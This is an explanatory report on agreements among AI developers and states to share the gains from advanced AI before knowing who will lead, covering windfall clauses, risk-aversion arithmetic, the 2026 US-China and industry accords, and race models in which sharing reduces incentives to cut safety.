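# Agreeing to share the gains from AI before anyone knows who will lead

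## What an early sharing agreement is

An early sharing agreement is a commitment between rivals building advanced AI about how they will divide the gains from it, made before they know who will lead. The rivals might be two companies, or two countries such as the United States and China. Since either could end up far ahead, each could promise the other a share of its gains if it does, in return for the same promise.

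An agreement must meet both parts of that definition. A pledge to test AI models for dangers is not a sharing agreement, because it leaves the profits and power with whoever wins them. A winner who hands out money afterwards has not made an early agreement, because it already knows exactly what it is giving away and to whom. Economists use *ex ante* to mean before the uncertainty is resolved and *ex post* to mean after. A homeowner who buys fire insurance in January is better off ex ante, but if nothing has burned by December, the premium looks like wasted money ex post. Similarly, whichever side turns out to lead in AI will have to share its gains under an early agreement, and will probably wish it had not signed.

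### Money, access and power

The simplest thing to share is money. A company could promise to pay out part of its profits above some level, and a state could do the same with its tax revenue. Rivals could also share access to AI systems, by agreeing in advance on terms under which the leader would let the other side run its best models or lend it the computing capacity to do so. Or they could share power over decisions, through votes in a joint body, a veto over certain uses of AI, or control over territory or raw materials.

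Sharing money, access or power protects a loser to very different degrees. If the leader keeps all the power and only sends a yearly payment, the payment lasts only as long as the leader chooses to send it. Access is even easier to withdraw, because the leader can switch it off in an afternoon. A share of power is harder to take back, so a party that expects to win will be slow to offer it. Formal treatments often count everything in units of "resources". That works for arithmetic, but the same number of units can be worth much more or less to the loser depending on what the units are.

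### Companies under courts, states without them

Two companies can write a contract, and if one breaks it the other can sue, but this protection has gaps. The research group Forethought notes in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that courts in most common-law countries generally do not let anyone sign away income expected from a contract that does not exist yet. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) The parties also can't simply put the money in escrow, handing it to a neutral third party until the outcome is known, because most of the wealth does not exist yet.

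States have a worse problem, since no court can force them to keep an agreement. Sanctions and the risk of a bad reputation help enforce agreements in ordinary diplomacy, but they may not deter a state that has gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder take nearly all future resources against everyone else's wishes. A state might have such an advantage if its AI could disable every rival's nuclear weapons before anyone fired them, but a company does not have one just because its models score a few points higher than its competitors'.

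The two settings are hard to separate in practice, because AI companies have to obey governments. A contract between an American and a Chinese company would have little effect if either government forbade the payment.

### Why uncertainty gives the promise its value

The case for signing early depends on how the parties feel about risk. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives the example of Bob, who has an even chance of ending up with 100 units of wealth or 10, an average of 55. If he would rather have a certain 55 than the gamble, he is risk-averse. Most people are, at least about large sums, because the first units pay for necessities such as rent and the last ones pay for luxuries.

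Utility is the value someone places on an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those values, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Bob's utility is the base-10 logarithm of his wealth, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to him. His utility is 2 with 100 units and 1 with 10 units, so the gamble, which gives equal odds of each, has an expected utility of 1.5. His certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount he finds exactly as good as the gamble, is 10^1.5, or about 31.6 units. His average wealth under the gamble is 55 units, so he would give up as much as 23 units of it to avoid the risk.

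For each party, an AI race is a gamble. A party's win probability, *p*, is its chance of winning the race if there is no agreement. Suppose that *p* is one half and the loser gets almost nothing. A risk-averse party will then accept a guaranteed share smaller than half of the prize. If both parties are risk-averse, the smallest shares they will accept add up to less than the whole prize, leaving a surplus that a deal can divide between them.

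The case for sharing depends heavily on whether real parties are risk-averse in this sense. The paper assumes that the United States and China are, that they agree on the odds, and that both understand that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage if they make no deal. A government that valued the last tenth of the world's resources as highly as the first would see no insurance value in sharing. One that prized supremacy for its own sake might even give up some resources to keep the gamble. It is also doubtful that companies are risk-averse in this way, because an investor who owns stock in several AI companies has already spread much of the risk and may not want any one of them to insure against it further.

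### From a principle to a bargain

The idea began as an ethical demand on whoever wins the race to develop AI. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", which holds that people should develop superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in almost every field) only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that a company could honour the principle with a windfall clause. Its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and all of humanity would share anything above it. Making this promise would cost a company very little, because hardly any company could expect to reach the ceiling.

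Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues turned this suggestion into a legal design in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. An AI company binds itself in advance to give away part of any extreme future profits, with the share rising as those profits grow relative to the world economy. This is an early commitment to share money, but it is one-sided because no rival has to promise the company anything in return.

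Forethought's paper on exchange, published on 13 March 2026, argues that some deals are possible only while both sides are ignorant of the outcome, much as nobody can insure a house that lightning has already struck. Society would lose the chance to make those deals if it put off lasting commitments until after an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress becomes extremely fast. People who think about the long-term effects of AI commonly favour waiting, because by then people would know more and would have had time to reflect. Forethought's shorter companion piece, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, concludes that people make such deals "early, or never".

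The paper sorts such deals by what the parties are uncertain about. Unlike ordinary bets, all of these deals can work even if the two sides agree about the odds.

- **The share of the pie.** The United States and China do not know which of them will end up on top, and they agree on a division in advance. Both gain because both are risk-averse. They can be risk-averse to exactly the same degree.
- **The size of the pie.** Bob and Annie will each get 100 units if the economy grows enormously and 10 if it does not. Annie is indifferent to risk. Bob agrees to pay her 30 units in the rich world, and she agrees to pay him 8 in the poor one. He ends up with 70 or 18, and his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5. Annie ends up with 130 or 2, and her average rises from 55 to 66. This works because the two of them feel differently about risk.
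- **Moral questions.** Ava thinks that there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true, and that resources would then do a hundred times as much good. Ben has no view on the matter. Each of them holds 50 units either way. Ben sells Ava all 50 of the units that he would hold if the theory is true, for 6 of the units that she would hold if it is false. His expected holding goes from 50 to 50.4 units, while the good that Ava expects to do almost doubles. The two would need an arbiter whom they both trust, and the paper suggests an AI model that they choose together beforehand.

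This report covers deals to divide the gains from AI, the only kind of deal that depends on who leads. The paper rates these deals as the most promising and the hardest to bring about. Part of their appeal is that they could benefit people other than the parties. A single ruler could impose one set of values on everyone, whereas two centres of power would let people compare alternatives and perhaps move from one to the other.

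The examples make the deals look easier than they are. Ava and Ben can write down in one line what each hands over, but two governments would have to specify what counts as a gain from AI, who measures it, and when the race is over.

### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

In the autumn of 2026 governments and AI companies reached several agreements about advanced AI. Nothing that they made public divides the gains.

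The most important development for a great-power deal came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official wording from both capitals. The two versions nearly match, except that Beijing calls it an AI dialogue, even though the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. In both versions the purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange is due in November. The two governments have therefore agreed to discuss the benefits of AI, but not how to divide them. On trade, the same summit set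 specific quantities. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), the two sides agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they also settled on some minimum safety measures, shortly after Washington had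 tightened its limits on the export of advanced AI chips to China. Those limits run counter to a sharing agreement because they withhold access from the rival. The two leaders did not agree on rules either, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates.

Among companies, the main text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company undertakes to build four layers of oversight:

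1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry;
2. an internal team that checks that those controls work;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, and they accepted that legislators might later turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The long extracts in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) contain no clause giving a rival, the government or the public a claim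 on any company's profits, models or decisions. The sums at stake were publicly known. Basu's (2026) report on the signing, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a leaked Anthropic prospectus with a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and talks that would value OpenAI at about $1.4 trillion.

The wording that comes closest to sharing is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. The signatories reaffirm an interest in AI that is "widely available to all". This is a statement about access, and it doesn't oblige any of them to provide anything to anyone. Their commitments concern common methods for evaluating models, accountability for harm, and warning each other of serious incidents. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations and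 to set up a public repository, so they will share some knowledge about safety. The governments include France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Neither the United States nor China signed, and of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI did.

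## How sharing insures both sides against losing

The 2026 agreements would not compensate a signatory that fell far behind. The value of such compensation would depend on the odds of losing, what the loser would have left, and how much each side dislikes risk.

### The two-power example

The appendix to *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives an example with two powers. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both value resources logarithmically, as Bob did, so their utility is 0 with 1 unit, 1 with 10 units and 4 with 10,000.

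Let *p* be the American win probability. The expected utility of the race to the United States is then 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or 4*p*. The American certainty equivalent is therefore 10^(4*p*) units. China wins with probability 1 − *p*, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). At even odds both come to 10^2, or 100 units. Each power would take a guaranteed 1% of the prize over an even chance of winning all of it. Between them they need 200 units to give up the race, and there are 10,000 to divide:

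surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| Favourite's win probability | Least the favourite will accept | Least the other side will accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus shrinks as the odds become lopsided because the favourite's minimum rises by far more than the other side's can fall. As the favourite's chance of winning goes from even to 0.90, its minimum rises by almost 3,900 units, while the other side's minimum starts at 100 and so can fall by no more than that.

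An even split gives each power 5,000 units. The United States prefers that to racing as long as 10^(4*p*) is no more than 5,000, so *p* can be at most about 0.925. For China to prefer it, *p* must be at least about 0.075. Within that range an even split suits both sides, and even a power that expects to win nine times out of ten would rather have half for certain. Outside it, the terms have to favour the stronger side. A split in proportion to the odds would satisfy both powers in every row of the table. When *p* is 0.99, for example, it gives them 9,900 and 100 units, both above their minimums. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests dividing things this way, by each side's chance of winning if the two fought for everything.

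Most of the benefit comes from keeping the loser out of ruin, and that takes much less than an even split. Suppose each power is equally likely to win and the winner hands over 5% of the prize. The winner then has 9,500 units and the loser 500, which gives each power an expected utility of 3.34 before the race, compared with 2 under no deal and 3.70 under an even split. A 5% floor therefore delivers nearly four-fifths of the gain in expected utility that an even split would, and the winner gives up only a tenth as much.

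### What the numbers depend on

These results depend heavily on the choice of a logarithm. Suppose instead that utility is the square root of resources, so it doubles whenever resources quadruple. Winning is then worth 100 and losing 1, for an average of 50.5 at even odds. The certainty equivalent is 50.5 squared, about 2,550 units, and the surplus falls to about 4,900. Powers with this utility function have good uses for more resources even when they are already rich, so neither will settle for less than a quarter of the prize.

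If both powers have linear utility, each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last, so each values the race at its average payoff of 5,000.5 units. Together they demand 10,001, everything the race would produce, and no surplus remains. Sharing does create a surplus if just one of them is risk-averse. If the United States has linear utility and China logarithmic, their minimums at even odds are about 5,000 and 100, leaving about 4,900 to divide. The United States would in effect be selling insurance to China, and it would want slightly more than half of the prize in return.

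The surplus depends as much on what the loser keeps as on the shape of the utility function. The more widely the gains would spread without a deal, the less there is to insure. In the original example the loser drops to a tenth of what it has today, which suggests conquest or something close to it. If it kept its present 10 units while the winner grew a thousandfold, the surplus would be about 9,400, still most of the total. If the loser instead ended up with 1,000 units, a hundred times its present holdings, the total would be 11,000, each side's certainty equivalent would be the square root of 10,000 × 1,000, or about 3,162, and the surplus would fall to about 4,675. This could happen if the leader sold its AI services cheaply abroad, or if other countries soon copied them.

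The 98% surplus at even odds comes from combining logarithmic utility with a loser who has almost nothing. Logarithmic utility is extremely sensitive to small differences at that end of the scale, so the figure shouldn't be read as an estimate. If the example had left the loser with a hundredth of a unit, each power would have settled for 10 units instead of 100.

A milder example in the same appendix is closer to two companies in ordinary competition. One side gets 100 units and the other gets 25. Each is equally likely to win, and both have square-root utility. The gamble is worth a guaranteed 56.25 units to each side, while pooling gives each 62.5. The combined surplus is 12.5 units, a tenth of the total. The deal is still worth making in principle, but legal and auditing costs could easily use up a gain of that size.

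Pooling also requires that the two sides' fortunes differ. If an AI catastrophe ruined both powers, neither would have anything to pay the other.

Besides providing insurance, a deal can save both sides the money they would spend on fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two players who may divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so even players who don't mind risk should prefer any peaceful split that gives both more than that. Such a split is possible because peace saves the $40 they would have spent on fighting. Rivals in AI could save money in the same way, but only if their agreement led them to spend less on the race, which a promise to share the winnings would not do by itself.

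### Whether states and founders dislike the gamble

The paper gives no evidence for its assumption that both powers are risk-averse. Fearon finds it plausible that states would rather split whatever is in dispute equally than take an even chance of getting all or none of it, because leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they have. He says a leader with the opposite preference would be like a compulsive gambler, who keeps accepting bets until the state is gone. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, and names Hitler as a possible exception.

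Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, extend the argument from wealth to power. They write that most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They conclude that an "insurance-like scheme" to redistribute some of the gains from superintelligence would generally be to people's advantage. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests that risk aversion is a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. But these claims are about typical people, and many heads of state and founders of AI companies got where they are by taking risks that most people would refuse.

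The case for sharing may be stronger because the gains are so large. The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers two actors whose combined resources are about to grow a thousandfold. An actor that starts with half and keeps half gains three orders of magnitude. Raising its share to 90% would add only about a quarter of an order of magnitude, and trying to do so would risk a war in which it might lose everything. According to a footnote, this logarithmic measure probably understates how quickly people's interest in further gains fades. It treats doubling an income of $100,000 as equal to doubling one of $100 million, but someone who now lives on $100,000 would care far more about the first.

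The best argument on the other side is also about abundance. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, very rich actors will put most of their resources into whichever of their wants weakens most slowly as it is met, and some wants may not weaken at all. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Followers of an ideology might value every additional converted star system as much as the first. Today's billionaires provide weak evidence that private wants are hard to exhaust. They donate about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

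Adding linear goals to ordinary ones would reduce the surplus without removing it. Suppose that each power has logarithmic utility as before, plus a linear ambition that adds one point of utility for every 1,000 units. Winning is then worth 14 points, 10 of them from the linear ambition. Each power's certainty equivalent at even odds is about 3,460 units, which leaves a surplus of about 3,080. A surplus remains because losing would still leave each power's ordinary needs unmet.

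Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes how even parties with purely linear goals could gain by jointly funding something they all value. In its example, people value the common good a thousand times less than their private one, but by pooling their resources they get a million times as much of it. This works much less well for two powers, because pooling can at most double what each could fund alone. They gain only if each values the common project more than half as much as its own.

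A desire for dominance is the hardest case. Suppose that a government values the last part of the world's resources most, because owning it would eliminate the last rival. If its utility is the square of its resources, it will not give up an even chance of winning all 10,000 units for less than about 7,070. Two such governments would together demand over 14,000 units, so no deal could satisfy both. Competition for status creates a similar problem, because two rivals who each care only about being ahead cannot both succeed. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* accepts that a taste for power over others remains a problem however much resources grow.

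How well the insurance argument works depends largely on why a state wants to dominate. If it fears being dominated, a secure half may be all it needs, and the argument applies fully. The essay claims that actors with unequal resources can still all defend themselves, but it defers the argument for this. If they can't, a state acting from fear will behave much like one that wants power for its own sake, and its rival will struggle to tell which it is facing.

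Founders may be more willing to share money than control. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven founders held 12.6% of the equity and 50.1% of the votes, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Their stake was worth $138.9 billion, or almost $20 billion each on average. Another billion can hardly change how any of them lives, so they ought to be willing to trade some financial upside for safety. But they might not trade votes on the same terms. They may want control as a route to more money, as a way to keep the company to its mission, or for its own sake, and a cash payment could replace it only if they want it for the money.

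### Leaders who gamble with other people's losses

Leaders make the decisions and populations bear most of the loss, though so far we have treated each power as a single actor with one attitude to risk. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models leaders who care only about staying in office. To do so, they must keep the support of more than half of the people they rely on for power. The better the outcome of a dispute, the more likely each supporter is to stay loyal.

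Suppose that a leader has 200 such supporters, and that under a proposed settlement each would have a 40% chance of staying loyal. The leader would almost certainly fall. A gamble with equal odds of lowering that chance to 20% or raising it to 60% has the same average, but it gives the leader about an even chance of surviving, so the leader prefers it. A leader whose settlement already secured 60% would prefer to avoid any risk. Goemans and Fey offer this as an answer to Fearon. Even if few leaders love risk across the whole range of outcomes, it may not be rare for leaders to love risk when they are about to lose office.

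Their historical example is Germany in the winter of 1916–17. Its political leaders, desperate for a peace good enough to present at home, launched unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain knew how dangerous the submarines were but still would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary.

An AI race could produce the same problem. The government that is behind has the most to fear from losing, and its country may badly need a guaranteed minority share. But if the public or the ruling party would see that share as a surrender, the government's leaders may do better personally by racing on. Conversely, cautious leaders can insure themselves and leave out everyone else. A payment from one government to another protects citizens only if the receiving government passes it on.

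### What shares in AI companies can cover

Anyone who fears losing to an AI company can buy part of it, and some of Anthropic's rivals have done so. Amazon and Google both sell models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic's IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion, and Google owned 13.4%, worth about $147 billion (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). If Claude takes business from Google's Gemini, Google gets some of the money back through its shares. The rivals arranged to share these gains before anyone knew who would lead, and ordinary company law enforces the arrangement.

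The protection is much weaker for Anthropic. It has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Payments under a sharing agreement would fall when the company did badly, but these commitments do not, so they add to Anthropic's risk. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are all non-voting, so they give the two companies no say over what it builds.

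The public can now buy the same kind of hedge, but only a small part of the company was for sale. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about 8.5% of the company if the total share count is inferred from Amazon's stake. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that up to 20% of the offering was reserved for small investors, or less than 2% of the company. People who live on their wages have the most to lose if AI replaces their work, and they usually have the least money to invest in a hedge.

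*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models what this kind of insurance might cost. Chen, of the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents generate the paper, except for a preface and most of one appendix. In the baseline case, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends jump at the same time, so their shares act as a form of insurance. If investors put the chance of such a leap at 1% a year, they pay 26.5 times annual dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for others. This calculation shows how expensive the hedge would be if people bought AI shares for this reason, but it isn't evidence that they do, since they may just expect profits to grow.

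The hedge in the model is also incomplete, because households cannot buy founders' stakes, private companies or companies that do not exist yet. A government can partly make up for this by taxing the winners. In Chen's extreme case, output grows tenfold while the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the owners of AI would then leave the household with about three and a half times its original consumption, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted. This remedy requires a government that can tax the winners, so it can help displaced workers in the leading country but not people in the losing country.

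A country without a leading AI company could buy into foreign ones through a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that the state owns. In the two-power example, a 5% stake in each other's gains would create the floor described above and raise each side's certainty equivalent from 100 units to about 2,180. Bostrom and colleagues point out several obstacles. Some companies and parts of some national economies are not for sale, and prices may rise so fast that a fund buys in only after most of the growth has happened. A country also cannot diversify its military power this way. The most serious obstacle is that a share has value only while the winner respects property rights. A foreign fund's stake would pay out if the leader was merely rich, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could cancel it when the loser most needed the money.

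## How sharing the prize changes the race

A sharing agreement can also change what the parties do before anyone wins, and this second gain doesn't depend on risk aversion. The agreement doesn't oblige anyone to slow down, but if the loser still gets a share, each side has less to gain by finishing first and so less reason to compromise on safety to do it.

### What patent races waste

Economists studied this problem long before AI, in models of companies racing for a patent. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled identical companies that each spend money for a chance at an early discovery. A company that spends more tends to finish sooner, though luck matters too, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. As more companies join, each spends less, but the discovery still comes earlier because more of them are trying. Loury also found that each company spends more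 than would be best for the group, because it ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition can lead companies to do more research than is best for society, and to do it too fast.

Sharing the prize can reduce this waste. Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100 units, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If the loser gets nothing, each company spends 25 units. (A company that spends *x* against a rival's 25 expects 100*x*/(*x* + 25) − *x*, which is highest when *x* is 25.) Each expects half the prize minus what it spends, or 25 units. If they instead agree to give the loser 25 units and the winner 75, winning is worth only 50 units more than losing. Each company then spends half as much, 12.5 units, and expects 37.5.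 Both are better off, even though their chances of winning are the same and neither minds risk.

How much each company spends depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Under an even split, both would get the same, so neither would gain anything by spending and nobody would make the discovery. Some of the spending in a real race is useful, so the best agreement may still give the winner a larger share.

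### Safety in a close race

Companies in an AI race can sacrifice safety as well as waste money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) sets out the standard model of this. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI succeeds equals the winner's level of safety, and if it doesn't succeed, there is a disaster.

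Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it stayed behind. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader raises its safety to that level, or to 1 if Δ/*e* exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity *e* of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

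According to the formula, a larger lead or less enmity would make the race safer. A larger lead is hard to arrange, but a sharing agreement reduces enmity by giving the loser part of what the winner gains.

The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. With two teams, μ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, the model gives no risk if neither team knows even its own capability, a 19% risk if each knows only its own, and 23% if each also knows the other's. Teams that cannot tell how close the race is have less reason to cut safety slightly in the hope of winning. With five teams that all know one another's capabilities, the risk rises to 45%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects.

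Among other simplifications, the model assumes that teams choose their level of safety only once and that the runner-up can always trade precautions for speed at the same rate. But its main point, that danger comes from a close race between parties that badly want to beat each other, doesn't depend on those details.

### What a pledge does to the leader and the runner-up

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to this model. The winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes, and the companies may like those causes more or less. Their "donation enmity", written *d* here, measures this in the same way as enmity between rivals. At 0 a company values a donation as much as keeping the money, and at 1 it finds the donation as bad as a disaster. If the AI is safe, the payoffs are:

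- winner: 1 − τ*d*
- loser: (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*)

If the winner pledges everything, both companies get 1 − *d* whoever wins. They have no reason to race, so the winner takes every precaution. In the baseline case there are two companies, μ is 2 and enmity is 0.5. Without a clause, the average level of safety is 0.77 and each company expects a payoff of 0.58. A full pledge is better for both if 1 − *d* is above 0.58, so *d* can be up to about 0.4. Both companies can therefore gain from a pledge to give away the whole prize, even to causes they value only slightly more than a win by their rival.

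Companies are more willing to accept the clause when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more from stopping it. With five companies instead of two, the expected payoff without a clause falls to 0.33, so companies would accept a full pledge with a donation enmity of up to 0.67. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every company has joined, so that none of them waits for the others to sign.

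Once the companies know who is ahead, a smaller pledge may be enough. Suppose the lead is 0.25, enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.4. Without a clause, the leader's safety is 0.5. A pledge of τ reduces the effective enmity between the companies to *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). The leader reaches full safety when this falls to 0.25, the size of the lead, which takes a pledge of 62.5%. Its payoff then rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.75. The leader gives away most of its prize but is still better off, because it no longer faces an even chance of losing everything in a disaster.

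A direct payment to the runner-up would work even better. If value is proportional to size, an enmity of 0.5 means that a company values its rival's share of the prize at half of what that share would be worth in its own hands. Under these assumptions, the leader needs to hand over only about 29% of the prize.

| Agreement | Safety | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
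| 62.5% to good causes | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 100% to good causes | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 29% to the runner-up | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The direct payment is cheaper because it goes to the company that has to be persuaded not to overtake, whereas a donation works mostly by making the prize less worth winning.

These gains disappear if the lead is large. When the lead Δ is at least as big as *e*, the leader can choose full safety without any agreement, so a pledge would cost it money without any benefit.

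### Signing early or late

Bova and colleagues compared an early clause, which companies sign before they know anyone's capability, with a late one, which they sign once everyone's capability is public. To guarantee safety, an early clause must be a full pledge because the race might turn out to be extremely close, while a late clause can be fitted to the actual lead. They found that companies would usually accept a late clause over a wider range of donation enmities than an early one. They therefore concluded that an early clause is credible, since companies would rarely want to leave it after learning who was ahead.

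That conclusion looks too optimistic, even in their own baseline. With a donation enmity of 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 under a full pledge. Without the clause it would get Δ/0.5, capped at 1, so it prefers to leave whenever its lead is more than 0.3, which happens in about 72% of races. In 56% of races the lead is at least 0.5, so the leader gains nothing from any pledge. The average that Bova and colleagues calculated for late clauses counts even these leaders as willing to join at a donation enmity of up to 0.5, but they would accept only a pledge of zero.

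The early clause raises each company's expected payoff only from 0.58 to 0.6, but it transfers a lot from the leader to the runner-up. Once the leader is known, the clause lowers the leader's average payoff from 0.77 to 0.6 and raises the runner-up's from 0.39 to 0.6. So the clause protects the runner-up well, but only if the leader cannot walk away. The leader would want to leave less often in a crowded race, where big leads are less common. With five companies and the same donation enmity, it would want to leave in about 44% of races.

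Bova and colleagues still advise against waiting for full information. Companies may need years to agree on a clause, and safety research may have to start long before anyone knows who is ahead.

### When fear of catastrophe is not enough

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team has some reason to be careful because taking more precautions makes a disaster less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which that restraint disappears. Two parties each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs the first mover *I*. With probability π, the AGI is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the other party gets a share *S*. Otherwise, a catastrophe occurs and each party loses *D*.

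- First mover's payoff: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Other party's payoff: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe would harm both parties equally, so it doesn't affect whether a party does better by going first or second. Going first is better if *V* is more than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). But the first mover expects to gain only if *V* is more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In this region, each party deploys because it expects the other to, although both would be better off if neither did.

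The two thresholds meet when the other party's share is

*S* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

With this share, a party also deploys only when deployment is worthwhile for the two parties together. If *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, the required share is 20/50, or 40%.

| Share of the party that goes second | Parties rush to deploy once *V* passes | First mover expects a gain once *V* passes |
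|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 49% | 625 | 73.5 |

The worse the catastrophe, the closer the share must be to half. If *D* were 1,000, the parties would need to promise 49%, far more than the 5% floor in the two-power example. An agreement that insures the loser well may therefore do very little to slow the race.

Sharing too much is also a problem, because it delays deployment. In the example, raising the share from 40% to 49% makes both parties wait until AGI is worth ten times as much. At exactly half, neither ever wants to go first, because the first mover pays for deployment and gets no more than the other. Tan argues that sharing too much is better than sharing too little, since the parties can recover from a delay but not from a catastrophe. That is reasonable if *D* is enormous, but less convincing if the delay means years without new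 medicines, or if a third party that hasn't signed the agreement goes ahead in the meantime. The parties could also reduce the delay by sharing the cost of deployment along with the gains.

An even split would not stop a party from racing if it thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose each believes that its own AGI would be safe with 90% probability and the other's with only 70%. Each then expects that going first would reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 20 units, more than the 10 that deployment costs, so it would go first even if it had to give away half the gains. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders who have justified racing on these grounds. Sharing the gains does not remove the worry that a rival will build something dangerous. To address that, the parties would need to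 inspect each other's work or agree on safety standards that both trust.

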